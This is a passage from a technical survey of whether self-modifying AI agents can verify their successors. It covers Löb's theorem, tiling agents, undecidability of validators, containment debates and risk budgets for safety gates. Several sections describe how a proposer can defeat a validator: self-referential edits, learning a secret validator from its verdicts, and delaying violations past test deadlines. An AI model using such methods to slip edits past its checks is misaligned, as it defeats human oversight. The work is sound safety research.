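Many edits avoid the problem. If B could send files only to a fixed list of 12 addresses, A could prove separately that each address is inside, without any statement about what T proves. A also needs no such statement for the lever-pressing program, because that program does not act on proofs.

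Löb's theorem is an obstacle even for Schmidhuber's own example of an easy target theorem. He suggests that a machine could readily prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine can establish only that its theory will have proved future rewrites useful. It still needs to get from "provable" to "true", which is the step the theorem blocks. Schmidhuber is right that a proved target theorem would cover all later rewrites, but he doesn't show that a machine can prove one for a successor that goes on acting on proofs.

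If the length of proofs is limited, the obstacle can be overcome, but only with long proofs. T can prove that no proof shorter than n symbols leads to a contradiction in T, but the logician Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that the length of T's proof must grow as some power of n. A system would therefore need a long proof to approve a successor that may use much longer proofs than its own. No single argument can cover every limit at once, because Löb's theorem also has a version for provers with bounded resources.

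The agent could also work out every decision of its successor in advance and check each one, but then the successor would add nothing. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this principle, a useful tiling theorem has to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent must instead reason from the successor's general properties, such as its goal and the kind of proof it demands. MIRI researchers call this Vingean reflection, and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) lists it among the problems to solve in designing highly reliable agents.

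### A threshold in proof strength

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be the original theory, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₄, because the axioms of T₅ state that whatever T₄ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. After five rewrites the agent uses T₀, and it can no longer approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀.

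A short definition can specify Tₙ for n = 10¹⁰⁰, which is more rewrites than any agent will ever make. A more serious problem than the chain's length is that theories can only get weaker along it. An agent can never use this process to adopt better axioms, and it can't even keep the ones it has if it wants to build another proof searcher. This is an odd restriction for a system meant to improve itself, although most practical improvements to an agent have nothing to do with the strength of its logic.

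The chain shows that a consistent theory T can prove some weaker theories sound, but can never prove the soundness of a theory that proves everything T proves. The threshold is therefore a limit on the strength of the successor's theory, set by the strength of the predecessor's. It involves no probabilities, and faster hardware, more search time or a more reliable proof checker would not move it.

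Crossing this threshold makes a proof-based validator miss improvements, but the validator stays sound. If a successor's theory is too strong, the validator never finds the required proof and rejects the edit. In von Neumann's circuits, by contrast, errors overwhelm the computation once gates misfire too often.

It is dangerous to try to remove the obstacle by adding axioms that say whatever the theory proves is true, where "the theory" includes the new axioms. The enlarged theory then proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ, including the false ones. A validator with these axioms can find a proof that any edit is safe, so given enough time its false acceptance rate goes from 0 to 1.

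These results limit what an agent can prove about its own theory, but the people who build the agent may have good reasons to believe that T is sound, and they don't have to prove it in T. They can put a fixed proof checker in the trusted base and send every world action through it. In the network example, a file could then leave the machine only with a proof in T that its destination is inside the network. B, or anything else, could replace A without a proof about the successor. However, every action would need its own proof, and the agent could never improve the checker or its axioms. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a narrow constraint such as this one.

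### Guarantees for an unspecified number of steps

Another method, which MIRI researchers call parametric polymorphism, lets an agent approve successors that use the same theory. It adds to the theory a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for an unspecified whole number. It also adds a weakened form of the forbidden step: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

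The agent now approves an edit if the theory proves that no data will leave the network during the next κ steps. Suppose A uses one safe step to install B, which has the same theory and the same rule. The theory will have proved whatever B does safe for κ steps, so A can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the installation step gives the κ steps that A had to prove safe. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. B can approve its own successor in the same way, so the theory need not get weaker from one agent to the next.

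This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the theory proves that it is consistent if κ is greater than 0 but never proves that κ is greater than 0. An outside observer can prove by induction that the theory is sound for every value of κ. The new rule holds trivially for κ = 0. If the theory is sound for κ = n, then everything it proves is true when κ is n, which makes the rule true for κ = n + 1. The observer can therefore conclude that the agent stays safe for any number of steps, and hence forever, but the agent itself can't.

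A comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that the agent never learns anything about κ, so it can always build the next copy of itself rather than eventually counting past κ and having to stop. But the method restricts the agent's goals, and it suits safety constraints better than tasks. "No violation for κ steps" can be split into one step and the remaining κ − 1, but "the task gets done at some point" cannot. For such a goal, the agent's proof assumes κ > 0, its predecessor's proof has to assume κ > 1, and each earlier agent needs a stronger assumption still.

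According to the same comment, the tiling results so far cover agents that accept any plan that meets a fixed criterion and, with some problems, agents that only ever improve on a fallback policy. The Gödel machine, which compares each rewrite with leaving the code alone, is close to this second type. The results do not yet cover agents that always choose the best possible plan.

Checking such arguments by computer has been hard. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle, a rule that leads from "provable" to "true", in HOL4. HOL4 is a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, a system that can make general statements about functions and sets. They had to assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that higher-order logic cannot prove it exists. As in the descending chain, they justified trust in one theory by working in a stronger one. Extending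 the method to a version of parametric polymorphism requires an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

Kumar's team then tried to prove in a HOL system that an agent in Botworld, a toy world for studying self-modification, would remain safe over several rewrites. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar called the attempt a massive undertaking. It produced much of the necessary infrastructure and a better sense of what the proof would take, but fell well short of the proof itself. If experts found several rewrites hard to verify in a toy world, a proof about a large language model and its harness is a long way off.

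### Probabilities in place of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggests that an agent could be very confident in its own reasoning without proving it sound.

Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost completely. If such a system gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it can give probability 1 to the claim that the statement's probability lies in that range. Consider the sentence G, "the system gives G a probability below 0.5". If the probability of G were below 0.5, the system would give that fact probability 1, but that fact is G itself, so G would have probability 1. If the probability of G were above 0.5, the system would give probability 1 to G being false, so G would have probability 0. Both cases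 are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The system can give probability 1 to the value lying within any given distance of 0.5, however small, but it gives only probability 0.5 to the value being below 0.5.

This tiny gap in self-knowledge is enough to avoid contradiction, and in most applications the loss of precision would not matter. The serious drawback is that no computer can run the system. Demski and colleagues call it computationally infeasible and say that a tiling theorem based on it would remain somewhat unrealistic.

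Their own work gives what they call mathematical sketches of tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. A property tiles, in their terms, if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. One version chooses a complete policy at the start. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the proof takes one line: for every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically without it and does just as well. But because this agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation, it has no later decisions to trust.

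The more realistic version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses between a green and a red button, has its memory wiped, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1−q), so it picks green only if q is above 1/3. An agent with a lower q picks red both times and gets $5, so it would gain by rewriting itself to plan both choices together.

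The tiling theorem for this version therefore has to assume such traps away, and it needs several other premises:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and cannot trigger further self-modifications.
- The agent knows that it will use the same decision rule later, although it need not know what it will choose.
- The agent's estimate of how good its best later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew that choice.

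The last premise is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The conclusion is only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so. The conclusion also depends on the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Finally, an agent with no wish to change may have been unsafe from the start.

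Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the most promising attempt to make probabilistic self-trust computable. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price in a market. Simple programs trade in these statements, and the algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The statement that a distant digit of π is 7 might be priced at 0.1 until the system has had time to compute the digit. The system can also price statements about its own future prices, and in the long run it comes to trust its later judgements.

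A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. This is especially bad for updateless agents, which act on what their initial beliefs would have recommended. It is also bad for safety when failures are irreversible, because a guarantee about the limit does not bound the earlier errors. A second problem is that the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any moment, and a statement that lists all those probabilities is longer than any statement that has one. An updateless agent that treats its own beliefs as observations would need probabilities for such statements.

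### What remains unsolved

No published theorem yet gives a computable agent that learns, reasons under uncertainty about mathematics and provably keeps approving successors as capable as itself. Demski and Martín Soto tried to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, but Demski and colleagues call the resulting version not very good, and it did not yield a tiling theorem. They conjecture that extra conditions on how the system reasons about very long statements would lead to one.

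Part of the difficulty goes beyond Löb's theorem. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant survey the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Its model has to fit inside that world, so it can't represent everything in detail, including itself. The Gödel machine does contain axioms that describe it, but writing them for a real computer and its surroundings would be an enormous task.

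Demski and colleagues expect even the best tiling theorems to cover only some self-modifications, because an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. At any finite time, some of its consequences are still to come.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that current self-modifying systems rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores instead of proofs, even when they are named after the Gödel machine, as the Darwin Gödel Machine is. They also construct a self-improving program from a classic theorem about programs that have access to their own code, and argue that it is equivalent to Schmidhuber's machine and shares its optimality guarantee. If they are right, it also shares the machine's premises, and for a successor that acts on proofs, the guarantee holds only if the old program can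 prove that switching to it is worthwhile.

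## When any program may be proposed: undecidability results

A validator that demands proofs rejects some good edits. If the edit space contains all programs, no computable validator can accept every good edit and reject every bad one, whether it relies on proofs, tests or any other method.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem has no general solution: no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever halt. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program that always halts can answer it correctly in every case. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that most questions about what programs do are also undecidable. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input.

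*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reproduces the standard proof, which turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose the safety constraint is "never sends data outside the network", and someone wants to know whether program X halts on input w. They write a new program that runs X on w in isolation and then sends a file to an outside address. The new program breaks the constraint if and only if X halts on w. A perfect checker for the constraint would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

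Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a network command, which is easy to check. If programs have no other route to the network, a validator that rejects every program containing such a command is sound, because the programs it accepts can't send anything. It isn't complete, since it also rejects programs that contain a network command but never use it.

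### An edit that is good only if the validator rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to self-modification in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Their validator receives the current program p and a proposed successor q, and it always halts with a verdict. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A sound validator accepts q only if q scores higher than p, and a complete one accepts every q that does.

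Let p be a program that outputs 0. Given any validator, someone who knows its code can write a q that does the following on input 0:

1. Run the validator on the pair (p, q).
2. If the validator accepts, output 0.
3. If the validator rejects, output 1.

If the validator accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the validator isn't sound. If it rejects q, then q scores 1, so the validator has rejected an improvement and isn't complete. Step 1 requires q to have a copy of its own code, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

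The argument works only if the validator halts. Suppose a validator runs each proposed program and accepts as soon as the program outputs 1. With this p, that validator never gives a wrong verdict. But when it receives q, it runs q, which runs the validator, which runs q again, and so on forever. The validator reaches no verdict and q outputs nothing.

Moser and colleagues show that the same construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that one program can score higher than another. Expected reward and success rates on benchmarks both qualify. The construction also works for a safety constraint. Suppose q sends a file outside the network if the validator accepts q, and does nothing if the validator rejects q. A sound validator has to reject q, which makes q harmless. Little is lost by requiring soundness in this example, because the rejected program does nothing.

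Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a validator that judges one edit at a time, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The explicit construction adds a formal description of how a proposer could exploit a validator it can predict, by writing edits that behave well only when it doesn't matter.

### Search, chance and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that no search program can find an improvement whenever the proposer offers one, even if it can read the proposer's code. This task is less demanding than judging every possible edit, which is also impossible, and it might be all a self-improving system needs. The proof constructs a proposer whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all copies of the current program p, which scores 0. When q runs, it computes which proposal the search program will pick from this list, then outputs 0 if the pick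 is q and 1 otherwise. If the search program picks q, it makes a mistake, because q is then no better than p. If it doesn't pick q, it misses the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a validator tosses coins, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3 and accepts any other edit with probability at most 1/3. If it halts on every sequence of tosses, it can use only finitely many sequences on a given edit. A deterministic program can therefore try them all and compute the exact probability of acceptance. If that program accepted an edit whenever this probability was at least 1/2, it would be a sound and complete deterministic validator, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any fixed gap between the two probabilities, even 0.51 and 0.49.

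These probabilities are for the worst possible edit. A false acceptance rate can also be an average over the edits a particular proposer makes. The theorem does not rule out validators with a small average rate, because the proposer may rarely or never produce the edits on which the validator fails.

Keeping the validator's code secret stops the proposer from writing q on purpose, but q still exists, so the validator still isn't sound and complete for all programs. Secrecy also protects less over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the validator from its past verdicts or from a reviewer's comments. It's hard to withhold all such information from a self-modifying agent, because a successor can often tell from its own code which edits took effect. A validator that changes its behaviour over time has the same limitation, since Moser and colleagues can construct a defeating edit for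 each state it might be in.

The theorems assume that the whole procedure is a computer program, so they do not cover a validator that consults a person. They leave open whether people can do better, but provide no evidence that people do.

### What soundness costs without completeness

The impossibility results apply only to validators that are both sound and complete. A validator that rejects every edit is trivially sound, and one that accepts every edit is trivially complete. A more useful sound validator accepts only edits that come with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that every such validator misses infinitely many true improvements.

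The reason is that a computer can go through all possible proofs in order and list every edit the validator would ever accept, but it can't list all the true improvements. Suppose it could. Let q be a program that immediately outputs 1, so that replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1. Then we could run any p while generating the list, and eventually either p would output 1 or the pair (p, q) would appear on the list. This would decide whether p ever outputs 1 for every p, contrary to Rice's theorem.

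The list of provable improvements must leave out infinitely many true ones. If it left out only finitely many, a programmer could add them by hand and get a complete list, which is impossible.

With this score, the difficulty is often to prove that the old program fails, since it may run forever without any proof that it does. A safety constraint instead makes it hard to prove that the new program is safe, because a violation shows up after finitely many steps but safety means that none ever occurs. For example, if sending a file is a violation, the program that runs X and then sends a file is safe exactly when X never halts. A computer can't list exactly the programs that never halt, so it can't list exactly the safe programs either.

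Although the validator misses infinitely many programs, it may still accept others that do the same things. Suppose q never sends data outside the network, but no proof of this exists. A developer can run q inside a fixed wrapper that checks the address before each transmission and blocks outside addresses. The wrapped program is easy to prove safe, whatever q is. Since q never sends data outside, the wrapper never blocks it, and the wrapped program behaves like q apart from a short delay. So if a computer can check a constraint before each action, a validator that accepts only wrapped programs is sound and excludes no safe behaviour. The wrapper doesn't help with a constraint such as "nobody comes to harm as a result of this advice", because no check at the time of the action can determine whether harm will follow. A wrapper also can't prove that a program is an improvement.

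### Bounded run time and a finite number of proposals

Completeness becomes possible again if the validator only has to evaluate what happens within a time limit. Moser and colleagues limit each test to T steps, allow at most B proposals and limit the proposer's time for each one. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The validator tests the current program, then each proposal in turn, and returns the first with a higher score. This procedure always ends and returns only edits that raise the bounded score. If the proposer delivers every proposal on time and at least one raises the score, the procedure finds one.

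The self-referential edit now fails. To decide how to behave, q would have to run the whole validation procedure, which includes running q for up to T steps. That takes more than T steps, so q misses the deadline and scores 0, and the validator correctly rejects it. The limits can vary, so a more capable agent can have more time, as long as the validator can compute them before it starts.

For agents that interact with an environment, the result also requires finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of interaction steps and a limit on computing time at each step. The probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a computer can calculate exactly. Even then, with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. Practical systems have to sample histories instead, so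 they lose the exact guarantee.

### How accepted edits can lower the true score

The bounded theorem protects only the measured score, which is the number of tasks a program solves within T steps. The true score is the number it solves with unlimited time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of edits in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. Their construction has 2k tasks, and a program solves a task by outputting 1.

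The initial program solves every task but idles for T+1 steps first, so it misses every deadline. Each edit makes the program solve one more task immediately but fail one task that it used to solve slowly. After k edits, the measured score has risen from 0 to k, and the true score has fallen from 2k to k. With k = 3, the results on the six tasks are as follows.

| Edits accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
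|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

A validator that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three edits. Nobody is trying to cheat, and no program refers to itself. An ordinary benchmark with a time limit could have a similar effect if it rewarded edits that make an agent solve easy tasks quickly and give up quickly on hard ones.

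The damage in this example is limited because a deadline can only cause successes to be missed, so the true score is never below the measured score. The two scores are equal when no slow successes remain. The true score can still fall sharply in one step. A single edit that solves task 1 immediately and fails the other five would raise the measured score from 0 to 1 and cut the true score from 6 to 1.

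A deadline on a safety test causes errors in the more dangerous direction, because the test misses violations that happen later. An edit that only delays a violation past the deadline appears to improve safety. Even a perfect record before the deadline puts no limit on the number of violations after it.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short time limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit. In the example, a limit long enough to include the idle time would reveal the loss after the first edit. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations. It would make sense for the longer evaluations to compare each version with the original, not just with its predecessor.

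### Containment and machines built to halt

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a much broader conclusion from the same mathematics. It considers a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then harms humans. This program causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will cause harm. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds, could run any program, and concludes that containing it is impossible.

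Alfonseca and colleagues, however, define a containment strategy as one that blocks the machine when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, which requires both soundness and completeness. A strategy that blocks every harmful action and some harmless ones doesn't count, though most people would want one. They add that the best practical outcome is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. That is true of the total error rate, but all the errors could consist of blocking harmless actions.

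*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is completely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The response also argues that designers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

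Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine built to tackle epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. This is a claim about engineering, and their theorem doesn't support it. It is a reasonable objection, up to a point, to the suggestion that an AI should not run arbitrary programs, since today's coding agents constantly write and run new code. But the wrapper described earlier restricts only what leaves the machine, so the program inside can still perform any computation.

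Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that all its outputs satisfy a given judge function. They recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties and ensuring that every system halts. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations always halts, and if its input is L bits long, a computer can in principle check all 2^L inputs. A text of 100 characters at 8 bits each has about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter that runs the judge function on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable default. This is the same idea as the wrapper.

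Halting alone does not make alignment decidable, despite the title of Melo and colleagues' paper. For any program X and input w, we can write a program that receives a number n, runs X on w for n steps and misbehaves if and only if X has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when X eventually halts on w. A general method for deciding whether such programs are safe on all inputs would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. The exhaustive check works only because the number of possible inputs is also finite. The filter doesn't have this limitation, since it checks each output as it appears, but it needs a judge function that recognises every unacceptable output. Melo and colleagues call writing this function the main difficulty in practice.

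They also point out that an agent that repeatedly calls a halting model may itself never halt, and they suggest a global step counter to force it to stop. In a self-modifying agent, both the counter and the filter would have to belong to the trusted base. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps all look acceptable.

Gumbau Mezquita, in a preprint of June 2026, argues that the problem remains even for finite machines that always halt. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can verify safety across all finite hardware configurations. For one fixed configuration, the question is decidable, but computing the answer may take impossibly long.

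This reply has the same gap as the containment argument. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every statement, but a particular statement can have a short proof that covers all configurations. For example, "every output has passed the filter" follows from how the filter is built, whatever the machine's size.

In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether safety survives self-modification. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor, and the successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour. The property that a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe then also depends only on the original program's behaviour. If some programs have this property and others don't, Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor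 will be. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

The inference fails in the preprint's own example, where a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and the rule produces successors that answer at most one input. No successor has the property, so an algorithm that always predicts "no" is correct. The only undecidable part is whether the current program has the property, which the inference assumes is known.

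An agent can also keep changing and remain provably safe, for example if each edit adds a skill but no edit can alter the wrapper. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if the permitted edits are restricted enough, but says the restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. How much an agent would lose depends on the restriction, and the theorem gives no estimate.

Another theorem in the preprint correctly warns about the limits of testing. If a validator judges agents only by their behaviour on a finite set of test inputs, infinitely many agents will pass every test and misbehave on other inputs. This holds even if the set of tests grows with every edit, provided that it remains finite. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the same limit applies to all practical verifiers, since none can observe infinitely many inputs. But a validator that analyses the code can draw conclusions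 about inputs it never tries, for example by establishing that a program has no way to reach the network.

### From "no general procedure" to "no safe system"

An undecidability theorem means that every validator misjudges some program. It doesn't follow that there is a program every validator misjudges, let alone that every useful program is like this. No single program can be undecidable in the technical sense. It is either safe or unsafe, so either the trivial validator that accepts everything or the one that rejects everything judges it correctly, though the hard part is knowing which.

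For any set of consistent axioms, some programs are safe but can't be proved safe from those axioms. One example searches for a contradiction in the axioms and sends a file outside the network if it finds one. The program is safe if the axioms are consistent, but proving it safe would mean proving the axioms consistent, which by Gödel's theorem can't be done using only those axioms. A proof-based validator would reject this program, though little would be lost.

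Several recent papers nevertheless draw conclusions about all advanced systems from the general result. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Those theorems establish that a sufficiently expressive system can run some programs whose behavior no general method predicts. They do not show that it will run such programs, or that its outputs will escape a filter when it does.

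Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a related conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines relative to a stated set of tasks and resources. No computable procedure, including one that the agent runs on itself, can soundly and completely certify that a system is an AGI. Majumdar infers that self-improvement schemes that depend on such certification are ill-posed. This is a fair objection to a scheme that needs a correct verdict on every candidate. A scheme that adopts only changes it can prove are improvements doesn't need one, and it can keep improving without ever certifying that it has reached general intelligence.

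The theorems are a more serious obstacle when nobody can write a filter for the constraint. If safety depends on what an agent's actions lead to years later, the validator has to predict how the successor and its surroundings will behave over that time. It must then reject some harmless edits, accept some harmful ones or work with a smaller edit space. The undecidability results don't establish how many good edits a sound validator would reject, and the number could be tiny or ruinously large depending on what the proposer tends to write.

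Sound and complete validation is impossible when any program may be proposed and run time is unlimited, but possible when the validator can set its limits in advance. These results leave open a wide range of cases in between. For example, a designer might allow only edits whose effect on the score is decidable, prevent the proposer from learning anything about the validator, or give the validator much more computing power than the proposer. Moser and colleagues say it is an open problem which of these restrictions restores which guarantee.

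## Keeping total risk finite over endless modifications

A validator that cannot be both sound and complete may still be useful if it rarely errs. Over an endless series of edits, its errors must become ever rarer to keep total risk finite, but growing stricter also makes it reject more safe edits. Scrivens asks whether a system can keep improving under these conditions in two single-author preprints of March 2026. One sets out the theory, and the other, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), repeats the main proof and reports experiments.

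Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at edit n. Let TPRₙ (for "true positive rate") be the true acceptance rate, the probability that the validator accepts edit n, given that the edit is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. The second means the validator would accept an unlimited number of safe edits if it received an endless supply of them.

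### Why a stricter validator stops accepting

The proof compares how common an edit is among safe edits and among unsafe ones. Let ρ(x) be the ratio of these two frequencies for edits that look like x to the validator. If ρ(x) is 5, safe edits look like x five times as often as unsafe edits do. Let 1_A(x) be 1 if the validator accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. Then, taking averages over unsafe edits only,

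δ = average of 1_A, and TPR = average of ρ · 1_A.

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any α above 1, it gives

TPR ≤ (average of ρ^α)^(1/α) · (average of 1_A)^(1−1/α) = C · δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α.

The constant C depends on how much the safe and unsafe edits overlap, but not on the validator.

Suppose the validator gives each edit a score. Safe and unsafe scores both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are a distance Δ apart, which Scrivens calls the separation. With Δ = 1 and α = 2, C is 1.65 and β is 1/2. If the validator may pass only one unsafe edit in a million, it can therefore pass at most 0.165% of safe edits. The best possible validator does worse than the bound. It accepts every score above a cut-off, and its true acceptance rate is

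TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For δ = 10⁻⁶ this is 0.0087%.

Now let the false acceptance rate fall as a power of n, so that δₙ = c/n^p with p above 1. The bound becomes

TPRₙ ≤ C · c^β / n^(pβ).

These terms have a finite sum if pβ > 1, which requires α > p/(p−1). For p = 2, α = 3 is enough, since pβ is then 4/3. So if C is finite for such an α, the validator accepts only a finite number of safe edits on average, however long the series.

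The average number of safe edits accepted can be very small. The shrinking schedule introduced earlier gives edit n a rate of about 0.03/n², which keeps the sum at 0.05. With this schedule and a separation of 1, the bound on that average is less than one safe edit over the endless series, and the best validator accepts about 0.5 on average.

### The exception for slow schedules

The theorem covers schedules that fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Scrivens acknowledges that it does not hold for some slower schedules. An example is a rate proportional to 1/((n+1) · ln²(n+1)), which has a finite sum but falls more slowly than any such power. With Gaussian scores, TPRₙ/δₙ grows roughly like e^(Δ√(2 ln n)), which eventually outgrows the factor ln²(n+1). TPRₙ then exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/n, so its sum is infinite and the validator meets both conditions.

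This exception shows that the two conditions don't always conflict, but it has little practical value. With a total budget of 1 and separation 1, the best validator on this schedule accepts about 9 of the first million edits if all of them are safe. Each further tenfold increase in the number of edits adds one or two more acceptances.

Statisticians had already found the Gaussian version of this result. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, study how to test an endless stream of scientific hypotheses while limiting the chance of ever announcing a false discovery. Their formula for the expected number of true discoveries sums the same Gaussian expression as above, and the sum is finite for every power-law schedule. They recommend logarithmic schedules like the one above when testing has no planned end, but warn that a schedule that falls too slowly leaves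 part of the error budget unused if testing stops early. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), which concerns clinical trials that keep adding treatments, also finds the power of such fixed schedules unconvincing, because later hypotheses face ever stricter tests.

### A million edits and 87 acceptances

A developer who knows the number of edits in advance can do better by spreading the budget evenly. For N edits and budget B, every edit gets δ = B/N, and the largest possible sum of true acceptance rates is

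N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

Spreading the risk budget evenly across edits is best because each further increase in δ raises TPR by less. For a million edits, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1, δ is one in a million, so the cut-off lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean of the unsafe edits and 3.75 above the mean of the safe ones. If all the proposals are safe, about 87 of them score above the cut-off and the validator accepts them. A budget of 0.05 would reduce this to 7.6.

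Scrivens calls this ceiling universal and says that it grows more slowly than any power of N. That growth rate is a property of Gaussian curves. Other shapes give very different results:

| Edits (all safe, budget 1) | Gaussian scores, separation 1 | Laplace scores, separation 1 | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 4.1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 4.1 | 1,000 |

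A Laplace curve has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially. With the same spread and separation as in the Gaussian case, no score is more than 4.1 times as common among safe edits as among unsafe ones. A budget of 1 therefore allows at most 4.1 acceptances, and even the slow schedules fail. In the last column, an unsafe edit gets a random score between 0 and 1, and a safe edit gets the square of such a score. Safe edits are therefore concentrated near 0, and accepting only scores below δ gives TPR = √δ. The ceiling grows as √N, and even the schedule c/n² gives TPRs of √c/n, whose sum is infinite.

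The squared scores are consistent with the Hölder proof, which for p = 2 requires the average of ρ^α to be finite for some α above 2. Here the average is infinite for every α of 2 or more, so the proof does not apply. But the scores contradict a second proof by Scrivens, which assumes only that the average is finite for some α above 1.

Scrivens estimates separations between 0.059 and 0.091 for random changes to three simulated robot controllers. At 0.091, the Gaussian ceiling for a million edits and a budget of 1 is only 1.6. But the extreme tails determine how many edits a very strict validator accepts, and a few hundred or thousand test edits provide almost no information about one-in-a-million events.

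### Accepting only edits near a verified agent

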